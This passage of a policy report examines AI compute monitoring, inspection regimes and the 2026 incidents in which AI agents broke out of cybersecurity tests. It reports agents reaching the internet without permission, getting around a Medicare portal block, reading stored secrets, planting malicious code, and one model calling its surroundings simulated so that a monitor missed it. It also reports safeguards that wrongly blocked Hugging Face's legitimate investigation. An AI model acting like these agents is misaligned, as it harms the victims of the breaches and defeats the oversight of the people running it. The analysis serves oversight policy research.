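| Length of run | Monthly satellite review | Quarterly report | Annual audit |
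|---|---|---|---|
| 290 days | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| 29 days | 96% | 32% | 8% |
| 3 days | 10% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 7 hours | 1% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

These figures overstate the monitor's chance of catching a training run in time. They count every check made during a run as detecting it, although a satellite can't see what chips are computing and a dishonest developer would leave the run out of its report. They also count a check on the last day of training as a success.

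A secret project would need somewhere to house its chips. If it needed a new site as large as Abilene, where the first building took about 16 months, monthly satellite images could provide more than a year of warning, but they would provide none if the developer used existing buildings. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s that normally serves customers could switch to training overnight and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

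Declared sites therefore need continuous measurement, such as the power meters that detected most disguised training within a day in simulations. Even that would be too slow to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which would finish in less than a day. Periodic checks could help enforce a limit near 10^26 FLOP, but they are far too slow for the strictest proposed ban. They will also become less useful for catching training that reaches a given ability, as the compute required falls. If it falls tenfold in a year, a run that takes 290 days on 10,000 chips this year would take 29 days next year.

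### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The training-time figures are based on the assumption that people who see a warning sign will understand it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence about whether they do.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Public: 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
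| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Mid-August | Government: 10 September; public: 24 September |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | Earliest in April | Anthropic, in a later review | 23–24 July | Victims: from 27 July; public: 30 July |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic, in a later review | August | Public: after 31 August |
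| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Public: by 24 September |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's technical report. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. After the agents overloaded an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI took the server offline and repaired the weakness. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

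The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which left enough time to prevent it. The staff on call may have expected odd traffic from a test of hacking skill. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted alert system. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know whose model it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen login credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the intruder had taken them, which is how OpenAI realised the intruder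 was its own system, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got around a block on the Medicare statistics portal and opened files that weren't public. The portal holds only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

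OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, nearly four weeks later, which was 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

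Anthropic also looked for incidents only after another company had found some. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which followed a disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day of starting the review. In each case, a testing partner's system had been connected to the internet by mistake. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed the break-ins.

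That search missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out some of the records. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, according to its alignment assessment of the four incidents. The runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody reading the logs once a week would usually have been too late to stop them.

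In one of these incidents, even an hour's delay was too long to prevent harm. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the library's own security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

Less is publicly known about Google's case. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* says Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's January and April incidents happened earlier, although the report calls Gemini's the first known case of its kind.

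Among the six break-ins for which the order of discovery is known, the victim noticed first in one and the developers noticed first in the other five, but only during reviews that followed the Hugging Face attack. Neither the press nor a government was first in any of them. If Hugging Face's security team had been less alert, those five might have stayed unknown for much longer, although OpenAI's security tool raised another alarm on 19 July that might have led the company to the truth anyway.

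US Representative Greg Casar (2026) told Anthropic that its answers gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His criticism was reasonable, because Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and about three months after the earliest breach it then knew of.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from six break-ins without knowing how many others went unnoticed. Casar also asked how often Anthropic's internal models had left their permitted environments in the past year, and wrote that the company hadn't answered. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This sample is larger, but the total number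 of incidents, including unnoticed ones, is still unknown.

The record could also make things look worse than they are. A developer that stops an agent within seconds has little reason to say so publicly, so the public mostly hears about failures. The agents in these tests also had fewer safeguards than the products customers use. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

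Much of the evidence comes from the developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report of METR and Redwood's visit, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But Greenblatt points out in a summary of the investigation that OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings missed in May and June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own report.

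These companies also had records to search and chose to publish what they found. A developer running a secret project might keep no such records and publish nothing, so the delays in 2026 are probably a poor guide to how long deliberate concealment could last.

### Confirming, deciding and stopping

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, including credentials for the security tool itself.

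OpenAI took ten days after the alert to stop everything, even though it owned the model and needed nobody's permission to switch it off. It blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference involving the research model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

Australia's government took days to get the news to the right people. Staff read OpenAI's email on 11 September, the day after it arrived, but Services Australia didn't inform the national cybersecurity agency until 15 September. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office heard only a few days before he announced the breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

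A future monitor might need 5 days to get a warning to the right officials, as Australia did. Stopping the work might take another 6 days, the time from OpenAI's alert to its shutdown of the research model. The monitor would therefore have to notice a 29-day run by day 18 to stop it before it finished. With monthly checks, the chance of noticing it by then is about 60%, compared with a 96% chance of noticing it at all. With quarterly reports, the chance of noticing it by day 18 is about 20%. A three-day run would finish before the warning reached the officials.

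The companies' wider pauses show that developers can interrupt their work, though neither stopped all AI development. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to Casar's letter.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan describes this more broadly, as a pause in training unreleased models. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had restarted, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic had already spent about a month in the spring repairing its training environments,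 but it froze only changes to them during that time.

Developers can save time by deciding in advance what should trigger a stop. Anthropic has built a program that blocks an agent's action if the agent seems to be escaping a test, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't answer. A false alarm does little harm when it interrupts one test. If a government used the same approach to switch off a whole data centre, a mistake could cut off thousands of businesses, so officials would want to confirm the alarm first.

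### Whether there will be earlier warnings

If AI improves gradually, a model that can nearly take over a large network should appear before one that can. It should cause smaller incidents, and people should have time to learn from them. The events of 2026 partly support this view. None of the known break-ins caused mass harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls afterwards.

Future models may give less warning. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but adds that it might be the last. Anthropic's experiments give one reason to worry. The company tested whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Those that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted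 this as true. But Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the time between the first warning and a dangerous system. Suppose that at today's pace the first clear sign would appear 180 days before the danger, a figure invented for illustration. If a developer took 60 days to discover the sign, about as long as OpenAI took in the Australian case, and officials took 11 days to respond, they would have 109 days to spare. If progress became three times faster, the sign would appear only 60 days before the danger, and the response would be 11 days late. On these figures, a speed-up of just over 2.5 times would use up the whole margin.

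Progress may not accelerate much, because experiments need chips and new data centres take time to build. But developers could run better algorithms on chips they already have, so slow construction would limit progress less than it seems.

AI could help defenders respond faster too. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the first models it tried blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Preparing such tools in advance would save time in the next emergency.

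People would still have to decide whether to stop a project, and they might not realise how little time they had. Ho and colleagues' method usually took two or three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, but in the example with progress three times as fast, the whole warning time was 60 days.

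## Who would run the monitoring, and what limits its powers

A timely warning helps only if someone has the right to enter the building and shut down the chips. OpenAI could stop its own agents in July 2026 without asking anyone, but a monitor that suspected a foreign military laboratory would need permission from the government that ran it. If governments gave a monitor enough access to find every dangerous project, its inspectors could use that access to steal secrets or watch innocent people.

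### Four possible monitors

A national regulator would be the easiest to set up, because a government can already fine, search and close companies on its own territory. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how such a regulator could grow. Companies would begin by telling it about their largest training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments before starting a run, and eventually they might need approval both to train a model and to release it. *A Narrow Path* also begins with national laws and adds international institutions in a later phase.

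The United States could do a lot alone, since five American companies hold most of the world's AI compute. But MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

A coalition of allies could use access to chips to press countries to regulate AI developers. In Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would check that each member's rules for developers met a common standard, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. He points out that each item on the control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The threat is weaker against China, which is building its own chip industry. Belfield would also have the allies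 train the largest models together, so the same governments would build the most advanced systems and judge whether they were safe.

MIRI's draft relies on an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries. A technical body under the council would track chips and inspect sites. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre.

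The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different deal between the same two governments, called Plan A. In its scenario, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan needs declarations and hardware modifications covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. Each side could destroy the other's AI hardware if it thought the other was doing something unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, argues that the plan offers too few options between arguing and destroying hardware. MIRI's draft has more intermediate steps. A country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, and the council could then order extra monitoring or call for sanctions.

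A world inspectorate would employ its own inspectors. For *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published with Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, because hundreds of states can't easily organise visits to one another. The researchers propose a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. It would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

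| Design | Members | What it covers | Inspection rights | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator, as in *A Narrow Path* | One country | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Entry under national law | Fines, closure, prosecution |
| Coalition of allies, as in Belfield's plan | The United States and partners | Runs of about 10^26 FLOP and above | Audits of national systems, then of data centres | No advanced chips |
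| US-China agreement, as in MIRI's draft | The United States and China, then others | Monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Inspectors stationed at declared sites, plus visits to suspicious ones | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |
| US-China agreement, as in Plan A | A consortium of governments | About 99% of AI compute | Mutual inspections | Destruction of AI hardware |
| World inspectorate, as in the Uppsala proposal | Any country | Unusual patterns of computing, and the largest sites | Routine visits, and visits after an alarm | Not set out |

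These designs can support one another. For example, MIRI's draft would require each member to have a domestic agency that enforces the research rules. An international body could do little without national officials who can get a search warrant, and a country that builds a good regulator now would lose nothing if a treaty came later. But only the designs that include China would give anyone a right to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

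### How many inspectors it would take

MIRI's researchers think inspectors would have to stay at declared sites at first, because chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night takes 17,520 working hours a year, so each site would need ten inspectors if each worked about 1,750 hours. The 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the older estimate would need 3,350 to 13,250 inspectors.

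Nuclear oversight already offers two cheaper models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns each commercial nuclear power plant two resident inspectors, who don't have to provide round-the-clock coverage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or about 2.3 per facility.

| Model | Needed for 335 sites | Needed for 1,325 sites |
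|---|---|---|
| Two inspectors present at all hours | 3,350 posts | 13,250 posts |
| Two resident inspectors | 670 posts | 2,650 posts |
| Visits at the IAEA's rate | 770 visits a year | 3,060 visits a year |

The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors and a regular budget of roughly €80 million a year. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, which also pays for work unrelated to inspections. If each AI inspector cost $250,000 a year, including travel, equipment and support staff, the full presence would cost between $0.8 billion and $3.3 billion a year.

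That is far more than either agency could pay, but it is small compared with the cost of the data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s holds about $400 million of hardware at $40,000 per chip. Its ten inspectors would cost $2.5 million a year, or 0.6% of the hardware's cost, so a modest fee on operators could pay for them.

Enforcing a limit as strict as MIRI's would require far more inspectors if the chips stayed where they are. Stationing ten at each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would take 100,000 to 300,000 people. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring owners to move any group of more than 16 H100s to a declared site, and by letting the technical body demand fewer, larger sites. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents, housing 100,000 at each site would mean 500 sites and, at ten per site, 5,000 inspectors. Large sites are also easier to bomb, which MIRI's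 researchers consider an advantage because it makes the threat of enforcement more credible.

Finding people with the right skills could be harder than paying for them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most AI inspectors wouldn't need a senior engineer's expertise, because technicians can count chips and look after cameras. But if one post in ten did require it, the monitor would need 335 to 1,325 specialists. MIRI's researchers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, so the monitor would have to recruit the equivalent of 7% to 27% of them.

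The OPCW also limits how long its inspectors can stay, usually to seven years, and so loses experienced people. Such a rule would do more damage at an AI monitor because its inspectors would have to keep relearning the job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures from 1997 still largely work, but that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

Instruments can replace some inspectors. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Two visits a year would be far too few to catch a month-long training run, but they might be enough to check that a power meter still worked and nobody had tampered with it. The best use of a few thousand inspectors is probably to station some at the largest sites and have the rest visit smaller ones without warning.

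### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives officials no new right to enter a laboratory.

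The United States and China agreed that month to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Neither is a verification system. The White House gave no start date for the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what the two governments would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

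Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions any way to verify compliance. Verification would be very difficult because the evidence would be inside each country's command systems, and an officer could be nominally involved while approving every recommendation within a second.

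The US government openly opposes both slowing AI development and sharing access, a position sharply at odds with letting Chinese inspectors into Californian laboratories. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up". In Shenzhen he told other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

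Beijing sounds friendlier to international rules. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, that could set rules for AI (Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, 2025). But he presents it mainly as a way to spread the technology, and has warned that unequal access to AI could create new injustices. Those aims don't fit well with slower development. China's foreign and commerce ministries also opposed the American rule of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They would probably see a coalition that controlled chips in the same way.

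On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. It asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so endorsing it didn't commit either company to slowing down or admitting foreign inspectors.

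Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think governments could start monitoring without new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, code and computing logs. They might notice, for example, if a company let AI agents take over its research, which a power meter couldn't show.

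The engineering is at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware company that would profit from a US-China verification deal, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* a pilot system for rerunning declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of Plan A's verification as behind schedule or not started. Whole-lab inspection avoids much of this problem, but only at known laboratories. To find unknown ones, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellites and electricity data, which have gaps for sites below 10 megawatts.

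### Where the monitor might have no right to go

Governments often exempt their armed forces from their own rules. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed international rules for AI in weapons. Under MIRI's draft, sensitive data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners, although the draft acknowledges that this might seem unfair to other members.

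Exempting even one site could defeat the purpose of monitoring, because a government that wanted to cheat would do it there. A better compromise would let the army keep its code and data secret but require a meter on the building to report how much power it used, which would indicate the size of the work.

Countries that never join are a smaller problem at first. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), treaties commit all but ten states to not acquiring nuclear weapons. The main treaty allows five of the ten to keep theirs, and the other five belong to no such treaty. The nuclear system therefore places the fewest obligations on states that already have the technology. An AI agreement would have to place the most obligations on the two leading powers, because they most need watching.

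According to Epoch AI's figures, about 82% of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in the United States and China. If the world stock is 50 million H100-equivalents, the other 18% would be about 9 million, enough for about 300 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each lasting 100 days. American companies own some of those chips and would have to follow American law. MIRI's draft would deny new chips to countries that did not join, but would still let them rent chips at monitored sites in member countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. It probably could not sign a treaty alongside China, but it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

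The hardest case is a great power that protects itself or an ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected country has a powerful patron. MIRI's draft would make this problem worse by requiring every member of the Executive Council to consent to a visit to a suspicious site. The United States or China could therefore block any inspection of its own territory or an ally's.

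MIRI's draft says that its challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. MIRI's draft would also let a member sabotage or attack a suspected AI project without the council's prior approval, as a last resort and subject to later review. China could therefore veto an inspection of a warehouse near Shanghai, even though the United States could bomb the same warehouse without a vote. This leaves a country that suspects a violation with too few options short of force. Adopting the convention's voting rule could fix this.

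The Uppsala proposal would instead have an unusual pattern of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. The trigger would need careful design. At the rate seen in simulations, the power-meter test that Kimpson and colleagues developed would raise around 550 false alarms a year across 1,000 data centres, and MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Inspectors could check most alarms by asking the operator for records, and visit only for the few that the records didn't explain. A government could still refuse entry, but refusing a routine visit would be harder to justify than refusing one based on an accusation.

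Better instruments won't settle how many inspections are enough. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered two or three. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than technical findings. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which most needed inspections.

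### Inspectors who spy

The United Nations mission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, known as UNSCOM, relied heavily on experts lent by governments. Its inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out. UN disarmament inspectors didn't return until November 2002, and American analysts made their worst mistakes about Iraqi weapons while no inspectors were there to correct them. The UN staffed the mission's successor with its own employees to reduce the influence of national governments.

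Inspectors would be more tempted to spy in an AI laboratory than at a missile base. Counting missiles teaches them little about how to build one, but what they learn from reading a developer's code can immediately improve a rival's models.

Choussat and Khoja reply that whole-lab inspection would change less than it seems to, because staff already move between companies and talk freely, and states can already bribe employees or break into computers. A determined government probably can steal some of a company's secrets, but stealing selected files at the risk of getting caught is different from having permission to read everything. Developers are also working to improve their security, so this argument may weaken. And if the agreement collapsed, both countries would resume the race knowing each other's best methods.

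Under MIRI's draft, inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices from a training site, access to data would be recorded, and the United States and China would both have to approve the members of a challenge inspection team. But the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received, unfiltered. Their intelligence services would then hold the commercial secrets of every other member's companies. This rule is meant to let each power reach its own conclusions, which is reasonable. A compromise would be to share measurements and test results automatically, but release code and model weights only when investigating a specific violation.

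### Searches and researchers

Most suspicious buildings would turn out to have innocent uses, as about 50 of the 54 did in the earlier hypothetical example. Their owners would have let inspectors search them because of a satellite image or a tip. Under MIRI's draft, officials could also search people and vehicles leaving a suspected site while inspectors waited up to 24 hours to enter.

An AI law could require inspectors to get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection, as the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A judge on call could keep the process to hours rather than weeks. Licensed data centres could accept routine visits as a condition of the licence, as nuclear plants do, and inspectors would then need a warrant only for other buildings.

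Rules about research affect people more directly. MIRI's draft would restrict work on better training methods as well as large training runs. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A graduate student could end up on a list of people to monitor because of a thesis topic. The list might begin with the roughly 5,000 researchers at top companies, but MIRI's researchers also count about 70,000 people who attend leading AI conferences, and several million or more with basic technical knowledge.

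The draft suggests that a researcher's home government might sit in on these interviews to prevent misconduct. That could protect an American from pressure by a Chinese official, but it would also discourage a Chinese researcher from revealing that China was breaking the agreement.

Limits on research also limit what people can publish. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if the author doesn't work for a government. In 1979 it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. AI research is much harder to restrict because thousands of people already know the field and much of it is useful for medicine or ordinary software. The draft exempts research on specific applications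 that doesn't advance general abilities, but someone would have to decide whether each new method qualified.

Whole-lab inspection would also cover everyday work. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and propose giving inspectors access to companies' existing monitoring systems. This access would help detect forbidden research, but it could also show a foreign government which employees were in debt, ill or critical of its policies. Inspectors should have to record why they opened anyone's messages, and someone outside the inspectorate should review those records.

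### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for going much further. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. A small fraction of people would want to use one, ordinary policing would catch too few of them in advance, and cities could not survive.

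If one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, that is 800 people in a world of 8 billion, and a system that stopped 99% of them would miss eight. Preventing even one attack could therefore require watching nearly everyone, nearly all the time. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers look for suspicious activity, and officials check what the computers flag. He estimates that it would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he recognises that a government could use it for oppression, but he argues that the alternative could be worse if a black ball appeared.

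The economist Bryan Caplan made the opposing case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), arguing that a totalitarian world government would be a catastrophe in itself and could last a very long time. Earlier dictatorships had to compete with freer countries, and their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. A world government would have no rivals, and better surveillance would help it find opponents before they could organise.

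There is also a practical objection, which is that the people who run the cameras could build the dangerous technology themselves and would be the hardest to catch. A panopticon protects against lone attackers much better than against governments, which have built most of the weapons capable of destroying cities.

Bostrom's argument is valid if the technology is as destructive and as easy as he supposes, but large AI projects aren't that easy. Perhaps 15 to 30 developers have trained a model at the EU's threshold. Watching them closely doesn't require watching anyone else. Surveillance of everyone becomes relevant only if ordinary computers become able to train a dangerous system.

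MIRI's researchers also see this danger, but they want to restrict research before monitoring consumer computers seems necessary. They doubt that anyone could do such monitoring and say it would be morally undesirable. Their approach would mean surveilling thousands of people instead of billions. That is better if the research limits work, but a small group could break them with little hardware, and governments would then face the choice Bostrom describes anyway.

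### Power in one body

A monitor that could enter any data centre and switch off its chips would have great power over an economy that depended on AI. MIRI's draft allows for mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify what they were doing. The head of the technical body could immediately tighten the training limits or widen the list of forbidden research for up to 30 days if delay posed a security risk.

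The council could also amend the agreement by itself. Other members could suggest changes, but an amendment would take effect once every council member agreed. With only two countries on the council, the United States and China could rewrite everyone else's obligations. This helps the agreement keep up with rapid changes in technology, but it gives smaller countries a good reason not to sign. The discussion of Plan A's consortium raises a similar doubt about whether democracies other than the United States would have real influence, since China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

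MIRI's researchers accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft, because other kinds of monitor are possible. The researchers suggest shared control among several countries, narrow powers and openness as safeguards, and they could apply all three more strictly to the council they propose.

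The two-country veto would prevent some abuses, since neither government could use the council against the other. It would offer little protection when both want the same thing, such as keeping a third country from developing competitive AI. An independent court could hear appeals from companies and smaller members, and order the council to restore chips it had switched off without good reason. The draft also calls for a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue whatever the conference concluded. If the monitor's emergency powers expired at each conference unless most members voted to renew them, the council would have to persuade the countries it inspects that it had used them fairly.
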